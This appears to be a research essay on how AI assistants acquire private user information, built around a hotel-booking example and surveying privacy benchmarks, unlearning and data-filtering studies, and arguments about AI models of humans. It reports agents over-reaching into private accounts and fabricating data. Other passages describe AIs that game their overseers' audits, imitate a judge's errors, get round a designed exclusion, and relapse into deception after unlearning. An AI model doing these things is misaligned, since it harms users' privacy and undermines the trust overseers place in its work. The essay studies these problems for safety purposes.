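The figure for free questions is higher than 2.6, the average amount the record adds to her answer, because Robbie can hear the answer before deciding whether to read. If she says yes, reading adds just 1.4. If she says no, there is a one-in-seven chance that she has turned down a room she would like, worth 30 on average, so reading adds about 4.3. With a penalty of 3, Robbie would ask first and then read her mail whenever she said no.

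Low penalties for asking questions, along with reliable answers, therefore help discourage Robbie from searching her messages, but that effect disappears when Robbie can reuse what it finds. Suppose one search would settle fifty bookings, each of which would otherwise need its own question with a penalty of 3. The search then avoids 150 in penalties, so its own penalty of 5 makes no difference. The disclosure-risk term in Active Preference Acquisition also counts only once, while the benefit recurs. A designer could instead penalize Robbie each time it uses what it found, but somebody would then have to trace which bookings the messages influenced, which is hard to do inside a neural network.

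The penalty also has to rise with the stakes, since a fact worth 8 for a hotel booking may be worth 80 for a medical decision. If the penalty is high enough to stop the reading, Robbie also loses the full 8 whenever Harriet is on a plane, even if she wouldn't have minded. A penalty equal to the true harm would get the balance right, but the designer seldom knows that harm.

Language models may not respond this predictably to penalties for gathering information. In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 55 invented errands. Each errand lacked one fact, which the agent could get by asking the user, checking a public page or opening a private account. For example, an agent booking a ride from the airport could find the terminal on a flight-tracking page or in the user's travel account, which also held passport details. All three sources gave the same answer,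 so an agent that gave even slight weight to avoiding intrusion would never have opened the account.

On average, the models opened the account in 30% of successful runs, and in 45% when the user couldn't reply, even though the public page was still available. Telling the models to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the 30% rate by about one point. Labeling each source's intrusiveness as minimal, low or extreme lowered it by 7 points, and combining the labels with the instruction lowered it by 15 points, to about 15%. The models seem to have needed to be told both that intrusion mattered and which sources were intrusive.

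### A cap on what behaviour gives away

Harriet may also worry about what Robbie's actions tell other people. Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, introduced a limit on this for agents that learn by trial and error. One of their examples is a virtual assistant that sends emails and makes appointments for an owner whose relationship status is private. The limit uses *mutual information*, which measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action $A$ and a sensitive attribute $S$, it is

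$$I(A;S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(S \mid A) - \log_2 P(S)\big]$$

The mutual information $I(A;S)$ between the agent's action $A$ and the attribute $S$ is zero if the action tells an observer nothing about the attribute. The agent maximises its reward but must keep $I(A;S)$ below a chosen cap. On average, the action can't reveal more about the attribute than the cap allows, however much computing power the observer has.

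In one experiment, an assistant connected its owner to websites through any of four servers. The server that matched the owner's internet address was the fastest, so an unrestricted assistant always chose it and revealed the address, which was two bits of information. Under the information cap, the assistant spent its first turn buying a private network that made all four servers equally good, then always used the same one. It leaked less than 0.01 bits and scored 8.1. An agent that used random noise to protect privacy scored 7.5 and still leaked about 0.16 bits.

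The capped assistant could see the address throughout. Cundy and Ermon point out that an agent that knows a secret may do better under such a limit than one that doesn't. Suppose Harriet is equally likely to be in debt or not. If she is in debt, there is a 90% chance that she wants a plain room, and if she isn't, a 90% chance that she wants a suite. If Robbie always books what she wants, someone who sees a booking learns 0.53 bits about her debts. To get this down to 0.1 bits, Robbie has to book some rooms she doesn't want, so that her bookings match her finances only about 68% of the time. If Robbie doesn't know whether she is in debt, it has to get 27% of its bookings wrong at random. If it does know, it can make wrong bookings only when the right one would match her finances, and 22% is enough, so the cap gives Robbie a new reason to find out about her debts.

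Designers could also apply the cap to Robbie's files. That would be closer to what Harriet wants, but even a note that she prefers plain rooms contains 0.53 bits of information about her debts, so Robbie would have to make that note less precise or delete it too.

A cap on mutual information can also fail to protect rare secrets, because mutual information is an average. If one user in a hundred has a certain illness, revealing exactly who has it conveys only 0.08 bits per user, so a cap of 0.1 bits allows it. If the cap applies to each action separately, someone who sees a year of bookings can also learn far more than any single booking reveals. Leaks are also hard to measure. In a second experiment, Cundy and Ermon used a detector that assumed the hidden values followed a bell curve. It found no leak, but a more flexible estimate showed information leaking again in the later steps.

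### Noise in the preference data

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can change what a system produces. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs $O$,

$$P[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell which dataset produced it. Designers usually achieve this by adding noise during training.

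When people train a language model by choosing between pairs of answers, the questions and answers are often public or machine-written, and only the choice is private, though it can reveal a rater's politics. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore protects only the choice. Under its definition of privacy, reversing one choice can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1. Its method randomly rescales each comparison's effect on training so that the errors average out. The more obvious method is to flip some choices at random before training, so that each true choice survives with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$, or 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 1.

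They tested this on a model with three billion parameters. After ordinary training, the model favoured the human-preferred answer 64.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With their method, it did so 63.6% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 59.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Flipping choices gave 60.3% and 58.6% at the same settings. Standard differential privacy, which protects the whole record, reached only 55% even with a weak guarantee of $\varepsilon = 16$, and training took six times as long. Their method therefore protects raters' choices with little loss of accuracy, at least at $\varepsilon = 1$.

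But this protects raters from people who examine the finished model. It doesn't protect Harriet from her own assistant, and a version that did would ruin the service, because an assistant can't tailor its service to one person while behaving almost as it would for somebody with the opposite tastes. In the example where Harriet is equally likely to love comfort or hate spending, suppose Robbie knows which. If its booking had to satisfy $\varepsilon = 1$ with respect to her taste, Robbie could follow that taste only 73% of the time, and its expected score would fall from 30 to 16.6. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it would be 11.1, barely better than the 10 it would get without knowing her taste. The guarantee also weakens with use, because the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. Fifty bookings at $\varepsilon = 1$ come to $\varepsilon = 50$, which gives effectively no protection.

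Adding noise doesn't reduce the incentive to collect data either. The noise averages out over more comparisons, so a developer who adds it has a reason to gather more.

### Only what the task needs

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. Lawyers and engineers call this *data minimisation*.

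How much information an agent needs depends on its purpose. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", and suggests that with agents, the rule that they gather only necessary information can be tied to the task the user has authorised. That works well if the task is to book the cheapest room near the station. It works less well for goals that depend on someone's preferences, because there is rarely a clear point at which the agent knows enough. If the task is to book a room Harriet would love, much of her correspondence is relevant, and how much of it is necessary depends on how good the room has to be.

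Assistants can often manage with less information than they have, as the Active Preference Acquisition agent did when it left extra sensitive facts alone. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a way to find the least a request to a language model can disclose and still get a useful answer. A search program starts with the least revealing version of the request and restores detail step by step until the answer is useful. More powerful models could give useful answers to requests that disclosed less.

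More capable models also tend to take more data than they need. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,182 tasks, specified in advance the data each one required, and ensured that an agent could finish with only that data. For instance, an agent that needed two laboratory results could request those two fields or the whole patient record, including the home address and national identity number. Ten models from 2025 and earlier took more than the task required in between 7% and 52% of cases, and the models that completed the most tasks generally took the most. Adding a privacy instruction cut this rate by less than half in every model tested, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, falling from 48% to 36%.

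The extra data didn't help with these tasks, so this looks more like carelessness than a response to an incentive. That is mildly encouraging, since designers can correct carelessness without giving the agent a reason to resist. Warnings inside the data don't seem to correct it, though. When Zhang and colleagues questioned the agents afterwards, five of the ten revealed secrets noticeably more often in cases where the data carried a confidentiality notice.

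Agents also pass on personal details unnecessarily. *ToolMinimize* (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests, such as checking the weather near the user's doctor. Between 81% and 88% of the models' calls to outside tools included personal details that the tool didn't need. Even when given a privacy instruction, the best model did this in over a third of its calls.

A stricter approach takes the decision away from the agent. AirGapAgent, a design described in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, has a separate component that selects the data a task needs and shows the agent nothing else. The agent may still gain from knowing more, but it can't access the rest. The selecting component has to read everything, but it isn't trying to improve any bookings. The main drawback is that a request in ordinary language doesn't always make clear which data it will require. If Robbie finds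 halfway through a booking that it needs a loyalty number, it has to stop and ask.

### Training a sense of context

Designers can also train a model to follow Nissenbaum's norms of contextual integrity. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes one method, CI-RL, which uses about 700 invented examples. The model's reward is the share of necessary details it includes in a reply, minus the share of inappropriate ones.

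*It Takes Two* (2026) gives a precise account of the ideal. Let $N$ be the information that a task needs and $F$ the information that doesn't belong in it. The model should reply just as it would if it had never seen $F$:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid N, F, \text{task}) = P(\text{reply} \mid N, \text{task})$$

A model that achieved this would gain nothing from $F$ in that task, and so would have no reason to fetch it. To get closer, *It Takes Two* uses a method called SelfCI, which has the model write out why each detail does or doesn't belong. The method then trains the model to match two copies of itself, one guided by the reasons for including details and the other by the reasons for leaving them out. The table gives results for one seven-billion-parameter model. The last two columns come from PrivacyLens, a separate test in which the model acts as an agent.

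| Training | Includes everything needed and nothing else | Leaks in PrivacyLens | Helpfulness, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 47% | 2.45 |
| CI-RL | 43% | 40% | 2.31 |
| SelfCI | 53% | 36% | 2.42 |

The gain was larger in a test where private facts accumulated in a model's memory over 48 tasks. An untrained model leaked about 26% of them at least once, a model trained with CI-RL about 21%, and one trained with SelfCI under 5%.

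These improvements are real and reduced helpfulness only slightly, but a leak rate of 36% is still high for a system that reads people's email. The tests also scored only final replies. The model had already been given the private facts, and nothing in the training rewarded it for leaving email unread. A fact that doesn't belong in one task may also be needed for another. If Robbie has learned never to mention Harriet's pregnancy to a hotel, it can still use that fact when choosing her doctor, so it still has a reason to find out.

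Later training can also undo what a model has learned about handling private information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start to bring up private memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Giving no credit for looking

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes which of an agent's effects count towards its score. The designer picks out a "delicate" part of the world, such as a user's political beliefs, and the agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing that part. To work out the score, the designer replaces the delicate part with an estimate of how it would have developed anyway. In a causal diagram, this removes the path from the agent's decision through the delicate part to the score.

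In the first example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way scores 1. The short way scores 10, but somebody is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The new agent scores the short way as if the person were still there, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way.

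The agent has no reason to change the person's preferences, but it still observes them and takes advantage of what it learns. Used in this way, a path-specific objective would stop Robbie from trying to change Harriet's tastes, but Robbie would have just as much incentive to learn what they are.

A designer could apply the same idea to looking, by scoring Robbie's decision to open the mailbox as if Robbie would then book using only what it would have known without opening it. Opening the mailbox now scores 10, the same as leaving it closed, so even a tiny penalty for opening it would keep Robbie out, however many bookings the messages could improve. But if Robbie opens the mailbox for another reason, such as finding a confirmation number, and comes across her complaint about the bill, it will still use the complaint when booking.

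The designer also has to distinguish between ways of learning. Asking Harriet also improves the booking through Robbie's knowledge, so a rule that gave no credit for any new knowledge would stop Robbie from asking. Someone also has to estimate what Robbie would have known otherwise. Experiments alone usually can't establish this when the effects extend over several steps. When Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on a simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted more slowly with little loss of accuracy, but some drift remained as a side effect because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

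The opposite approach is to take away the benefit. Suppose Robbie updates its beliefs about Harriet's preferences $\theta$ only on evidence $e$ that she has knowingly given:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \begin{cases} b(\theta)\,P(e \mid \theta) & \text{if she knowingly gave } e \\ b(\theta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A message to her sister now has no effect on the booking, so Robbie gains nothing by reading it, and is worse off if searching takes any effort. For a single booking, this removes both the incentive to look and the benefit of having looked.

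When Robbie can also choose its questions, some of the incentive comes back. Suppose that only one of ten features of the hotel matters to Harriet, and that Robbie has time for one question, which has a price of 3. An answer about the right feature is worth 8, and any other answer is worth nothing. A question chosen at random is therefore worth 0.8 on average, which is less than its price, so Robbie doesn't ask. If Robbie learns from her messages which feature to ask about, the question is worth 5 after its price. Robbie can then book using only what she told it, even though it chose the question by reading her messages. To prevent this, the rule has to cover Robbie's choice of questions as well as its choice of rooms.

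Rules on gathering information should also cover what an agent learns from a refusal. Suppose Robbie thinks there is a 50% chance that Harriet is in debt, and people in debt are three times as likely as others to refuse to state their income. If Harriet refuses, Robbie should raise his estimate to 75%. She chose to refuse, but she didn't mean to give him evidence about whether she is in debt.

The rule excludes much useful evidence that people give unintentionally. A household robot that bumps into Harriet, for example, should learn something from her wince. Robbie also loses the 2.6 per booking that it could gain by catching her mistakes.

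It is also hard to make a language model ignore something it has read, so it is better to check whether it may see the data before it reads it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) traces this idea to "Hippocratic databases", which attach a purpose and the person's consent to each piece of data and enforce both whenever someone requests it. Those databases were designed for stored records, and such limits are harder to enforce on an agent that combines live data over many steps.

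### Getting the same fact from somewhere else

All these designs face the problem that a fact usually has more than one source. Suppose again that Harriet either loves comfort or hates spending. Robbie could learn which from her mailbox with 90% reliability, making the booking worth 25, compared with 10 for booking blind. Her receipts, calendar and photographs each indicate the right answer 80% of the time, independently of one another. If Robbie goes with the majority of those three, it is right 89.6% of the time and the booking is worth 24.8, so closing the mailbox lowers the booking's value by only 0.2.

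Closing the mailbox also makes the other three sources more valuable to the agent. Together they would add only 2.2 to the value of the booking with the mailbox open, but they add 14.8 with it closed. A penalty of 5 for looking through all three is therefore enough to deter the agent before the mailbox is closed, but far too small afterward.

Causal diagrams can help to find the substitutes. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) calls an observation "material" if its value of information is above zero. By that test, a source with good substitutes looks nearly harmless, even if it reveals everything. Carey and colleagues offer a more suitable test, based on whether the best decision would respond to a fact. The decision can respond even to a fact the agent can't see, if that fact affects something the agent can see and use. Harriet's debts affect her receipts, so Robbie's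 bookings can depend on her debts even if it isn't allowed to see her bank statements. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) suggests using such diagrams to decide which information needs extra protection. However, the diagram has to include indirect sources like the receipts, and designers won't think of them all.

A mutual-information cap works best here in principle, because it limits what is revealed about the debts, whatever Robbie inferred them from. But it covers only the attributes the designer named. Protecting a rater's choices doesn't protect the opinions in the messages the rater types. Contextual-integrity training covers only what the examples taught the model to recognise as a disclosure, which may not include hints. Penalties, access limits and path-specific objectives must all cover the receipts, calendar and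 photographs as well as the mailbox. Consent-only evidence works better, because it excludes any source Harriet hasn't offered, including ones nobody thought of. But what she does offer may reveal more than she realises, as her restaurant bookings did.

Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GapLeak*, tested whether web agents substitute other sources for information they aren't given. They gave agents a summary containing what the user wanted to share for a task, such as returning a purchase. The website then asked for something the summary lacked and encouraged the agent to add optional details. The agent could leave the field blank, but it also had access to the user's order history and account pages. In the shopping task, GPT-5.4 Mini opened 22% of the sensitive sources when the summary was complete and 46% when one fact was missing. GPT-5.4 opened at least 90% either way. In a travel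 task, however, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete, apparently because they could focus more on the website's suggestions.

When Cheong and colleagues told the agents to use only permitted sources and leave other fields blank, only 30% of the tasks succeeded, and 77% of those still involved an unauthorised disclosure. A list of permitted sources therefore needs something outside the model to enforce it. A filter that checked each form just before the agent submitted it removed over 96% of the unauthorised disclosures without lowering the success rate any further.

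By then, however, the agent had already read the records, so the filter protects the user from the website but not from the agent. Denying the agent access to the records would protect the user from both, but an agent that lacks a fact may make one up. In a job-application task where the summary left out an email address, three of the six models invented one in every run instead of searching the user's files, and all of those applications failed.

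## Agents built to model people less

Penalties, filters and access limits make knowledge about Harriet harder for Robbie to get or use, but that knowledge would still help Robbie pursue its goal. Other designs try to make Robbie unable to understand her in much detail, or give it a goal it can pursue without understanding her.

A *human model* is an agent's internal representation of how people think, judge or behave. It can be as simple as a formula for how often Harriet picks the better of two rooms, or detailed enough to explain why she quarrelled with her sister.

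### Approved models of minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an advanced AI that models minds only through an approved class of simple models. ("Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user.) Such an AI might represent Harriet as someone who answers questions and is sometimes wrong, but be unable to work out how to talk her out of something. It could still be extremely good with materials and machines. The hope is that many dangers, such as manipulating the programmers, require a detailed model of a mind, so an AI without one would be easier to make safe.

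Arbital suggests two ways to build an AI that models people less. The first is an AI that detects when a problem starts to involve minds and hands it to the approved models. This requires a reliable test for when the AI is modelling a person, including when it models something that people have affected. Almost everything a booking robot models is affected by people, since hotel prices and reviews both depend on what guests like. The second is an AI that doesn't improve itself, uses only algorithms its makers understand, and never has much ability to model people. Human monitors could approve each new subject it proposes to model, but they couldn't keep up if it proposed one every second.

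Programmers might be an exception. The AI could have a better model of some of their intentions, though not one good enough to manipulate them. It isn't obvious how good the model could get before it made manipulation possible, since an assistant that understands what Harriet means by "somewhere nice" has also learned something about how to please her.

A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter also found it hard to imagine an AI that is safe until it starts thinking about people, because a fault that serious would probably cause trouble in some other way. The second objection matters less for privacy, because an assistant without any deep fault can still learn more about Harriet than she would like.

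### The basement

An agent designed for *epistemic exclusion* neither knows nor seeks to know about a chosen subject. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to build an AI that doesn't know, or want to know, what is in your basement but is very good at predicting everything else in the world.

It is difficult to stop an AI from modeling one particular thing, because most facts are connected to others. Suppose an AI that isn't meant to model your basement has to predict your electricity bill. To do this well, it has to account for whatever is running down there, so it may end up with a quantity called "unexplained load" that rises when you buy a second freezer. That quantity would function as a model of the basement, even if it isn't labeled as one. Yudkowsky also imagines a good mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to ignore the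 rule that a number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and it isn't clear what should happen when someone asks for 3 times (100 + 10 + 1), which is 333.

Excluding Harriet's debts would have the same problem. If Robbie predicts her bookings well, it will probably develop some measure of how much she minds spending, which will carry information about her debts.

Yudkowsky allows that a practical exclusion may not have to be perfect. A designer could accept worse predictions about things connected to the forbidden subject. For example, an AI that doesn't have to predict electricity bills accurately has less need for a secret model of the basement. In Robbie's case, this means accepting worse bookings.

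A capable agent might also remove the exclusion. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes an AI whose makers have stopped it from thinking about superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. The AI notices that its reasoning always stops at the same point. Its makers probably installed the block, but a hostile superintelligence might have done so, and the AI can't check without removing it. This scenario is rather exotic, by the post's own account, but a preference-sensitive agent has a more ordinary reason to get around an exclusion. Facts about Harriet would still raise Robbie's expected score, so the exclusion works against Robbie's goal.

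### The case against human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a broader case in *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post about the safety of very capable AI. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge results, such as approving a result after a quick look. They use "human models" to mean models of these procedures.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and its makers test the AI on data from invented cities. Half of its designs are good, and the makers pass 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Then 90% of the designs that pass are good. Now suppose the AI uses a model of its makers to make bad designs look better, so that 60% of the bad designs pass. Only 60% of the designs that pass are now good, although the makers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant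 compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

Avoiding human models still leaves part of the problem. If the makers keep rejecting odd designs and adjusting the AI, they may gradually select an AI whose designs fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions of the AI, not throughout its work.

They also argue that bugs do more harm in a system that knows what people want. In the hotel example where the room is worth anything from −40 to +60 to Harriet, a record that shows whether she wants it raises her expected utility by 8 if Robbie works properly. Their toy bug is a flipped plus or minus sign, which makes Robbie try to minimise her utility instead. Without the record, the faulty Robbie expects the room to be good for her and doesn't book it, so she gets 0. With the record, it books whenever she would dislike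 the room, and her expected utility falls to −8.

A small change could also turn a system that understands people well into one that manipulates them. This fits Jiang's finding that one sentence of hidden instructions could turn customers' troubles against them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that if an AI accurately represents what people value, a blackmailer knows what to threaten. They also mention that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

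They concede that avoiding human models is hard. A transport system is for people, so even a description of the task contains information about them. It is also unclear how to turn a vague wish into an exact specification without understanding the person who made it. They conclude that designers should model people either very well or not at all, and so should decide early. That may be right for manipulation, where a half-accurate model combines several dangers. It doesn't apply to privacy, because an assistant that knows a little about Harriet intrudes less than one that knows a lot.

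### Usefulness and oversight

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that an AI needs a lot of information about what people want to be useful. Each bit of information halves the number of things the AI might do. If there are 1,024 hotels, it takes ten bits to pick out the one Harriet would like best, and three bits still leave 128. An AI with most of the bits understands people well, whatever its designers call that understanding, and an AI with few of them is much less useful. To illustrate the difference, Shah compared the voice assistant Siri with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. Some safety proposals, such as penalising an AI for its side effects, seem not to need human models, but Shah thinks this is because they cover only safety, and that an AI would still need to know about people to be useful.

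Shah also doubted that limited AI would help if someone built the more useful kind first. Preventing that would require strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of the others. The objection is serious for AI powerful enough to endanger everyone, but weaker for privacy. Harriet can protect her privacy by choosing a limited assistant even if her neighbours don't, although their assistants may still read the emails she sends them.

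In a later conversation between Shah and Garrabrant, the main objection to avoiding human models was that it rules out human oversight of how an AI thinks. The AI learns something about its overseer from each correction of its reasoning. If she marks a thousand steps as acceptable or unacceptable, the AI can get up to a thousand bits of information about her judgement. Designers who want an AI to know nothing about people therefore have to do without close supervision, even though supervision might have made the AI much safer.

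Garrabrant answered that manipulation and poor oversight are different risks, each worth some effort, and that far fewer people were working on avoiding human models. Shah still thought better oversight was much more likely to succeed, but agreed that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. This seems sensible, and it doesn't require building an AI that knows nothing about people.

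### Hiding the judge

In 2021 Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, considered hiding information about people from an AI for a different purpose. Suppose an AI answers questions and a person scores the answers. The AI could learn to answer honestly or to predict what she would say, and the two strategies give different answers when she is mistaken. If she is wrong about 5% of the questions, an honest AI scores 95% and a perfect predictor scores 100%, so the scoring favors prediction, which is the usual problem with approval-based objectives. But if the AI knows little about people or about how its training works, it may predict her badly, and then honesty is the better strategy.

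Christiano expected information about people to leak, because anything they make reveals something about how they reason and which concepts they find natural. The AI can also combine the two strategies. If it can recognise just a fifth of the judge's mistakes, it can repeat those, answer honestly otherwise, and score 96%. Even if all other sources were perfectly hidden, one form of the problem would remain, because the AI learns how people see the world by learning to answer their questions.

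A more general worry was that this is "security through obscurity". The AI stays honest only while a fixed set of facts stays hidden from it, but it keeps getting better at working things out. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people and its training very well, and would go back to hiding information only if other approaches failed.

It would also be hard to check that the hiding had worked. A developer can measure what Robbie's bookings reveal about Harriet's debts, because some users are in debt and others aren't. But general facts about human psychology are the same in every training run, and nobody can retrain the AI in a world where people think differently to see whether its behaviour changes.

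### What training text has already taught

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The leading models of 2026 learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Their training data covered how people bargain, flatter and make excuses, before anyone gave them access to a mailbox. An assistant that knows almost nothing about people is therefore no longer a realistic option for anyone using these models.

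It may still be possible to keep particular people or subjects out of a model's training. A model can learn that some people panic about missing out without learning that Harriet does. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested models trained on historical text, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models generally showed no knowledge of events after their cutoff dates, although the test couldn't rule out leaks. A model trained only on text from 1913 or earlier would learn plenty about human nature from novels, but nothing about any living overseer or how AI companies test their products.

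Asking an ordinary model to ignore what it knows is much less effective. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research, uses only papers published after the models' training data ends. It cites earlier findings that models told to disregard knowledge from after a given date still use it when it is relevant.

### How well exclusions hold

Developers can remove a subject from the training text or try to make the trained model forget it. Most tests have used medical or dangerous knowledge, so they show how well these methods work in general, but not whether they would work for knowledge about overseers.

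Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models that knew biology but not medicine. An otherwise harmless page may contain one medical sentence, and models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens (words or parts of words) instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

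In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, over ten times as much as models given safeguards after training. But they could still use the missing facts when the prompt included them. This is a serious limitation for a personal assistant, because most of what it could learn about Harriet is in her mailbox, not its training text, so a single search could undo the exclusion.

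A determined person can also teach a model a subject that was left out of its training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. A model with about a billion parameters then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone and 0.15 million with a standard method of removing knowledge after training. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text in the original training, and the model also got somewhat worse at biology.

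Removing knowledge after training is usually less durable. *KUDA* (2026) reports that people can restore the supposedly removed knowledge by training the model further on other subjects or by storing its internal numbers less precisely. This suggests many methods hide knowledge without removing it. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), existing methods mostly change the dominant patterns in a model's internal representations, which retraining easily restores. The paper's own method changes minor patterns instead, and its effects last longer.

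Removing a behavior can be as hard as removing facts. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) found that a few dozen examples could bring deception back. Training for honesty also removed abilities users valued, such as keeping a surprise or staying in character. An assistant that couldn't model Harriet's feelings might have similar trouble planning her a birthday party.

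O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) likewise argues that models represent dangerous knowledge and toxic language differently, so removing each is a different problem. An understanding of how people think is probably more like a broad tendency, since almost everything people write contributes to it. Filters are also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one that catches 98% of the unwanted material, but 56% of what it removes is harmless. Developers can accept that loss when filtering out material about biological weapons, but filtering out material about people would leave little to train on.

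Changing what a model tends to do may be easier than making it ignorant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about well-behaved AI to the training text, and their measure of misaligned behaviour fell from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Some experimental evidence also supports the worry that a model could infer information that was removed from its training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained on scattered clues identified a hidden concept and used it in new tasks, although no single clue was enough to identify it. If an AI company removed its evaluation methods from the training text but left in thousands of complaints that former evaluators had posted on forums, a model might be able to reconstruct the methods from them.

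Excluding precise facts still seems worth trying when they appear in few places and the agent doesn't need them for its work. Facts about how a company checks its models may fit this description, but Harriet's taste in hotels doesn't, because Robbie needs to know it and she reveals it all the time.

### Keeping people's options open

Robbie could make sure that Harriet can get what she wants without finding out what it is. Suppose a plain room is worth 20 to her and the expensive one is worth anything from −40 to +60. If Robbie reserves both with free cancellation and she keeps the one she prefers, the expected result is 28. Robbie would do equally well by knowing her exact valuation beforehand, but this way doesn't have to read anything to learn it.

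Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed assistance of this kind. Their assistant tries to increase a person's ability to control her surroundings, which researchers call her *empowerment*. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version that works in more complicated settings. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

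Here $s_t$ is the present state, $a^H_t$ is the person's current action, $s^+$ is a later state, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The mutual information $I$ measures how much her action reveals about what happens later, so it is high when different actions lead to different results. If Robbie books one room that nobody can cancel, her choice tonight makes no difference, so $I$ is 0 bits. If Robbie holds two rooms and she is equally likely to take either, $I$ is 1 bit.

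The objective counts results whether or not she likes them. If she picks at random between two suites that differ only in carpet colour, she gets one bit. If she chooses between a wonderful suite and a poor room, and takes the suite 90% of the time, she gets only 0.47 bits. A Robbie that followed this objective literally would therefore offer her the choice of carpet colour instead of the choice between the suite and the room.

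Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period,

$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses what is better for her. Increasing her empowerment therefore raises the minimum reward she can expect. However, the average is over everything she might want, and the proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all outcomes. This says little about Harriet, who has definite tastes and no wish to sleep at the station.

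In experiments with the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant shared a kitchen with a simulated player that imitated human play. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Assistant that empowers the player | Assistant that infers the player's goal | Assistant that moves at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

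The empowering assistant did best in all three kitchens. In one episode, it waited for the player to put an onion in a pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. In the cramped room, an assistant that inferred the player's goal did worse than one that moved at random, perhaps because it got in the way when it guessed wrong.

People also choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having one. They add that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a tool for taking power away from political opponents, so sign errors are still dangerous with this approach.

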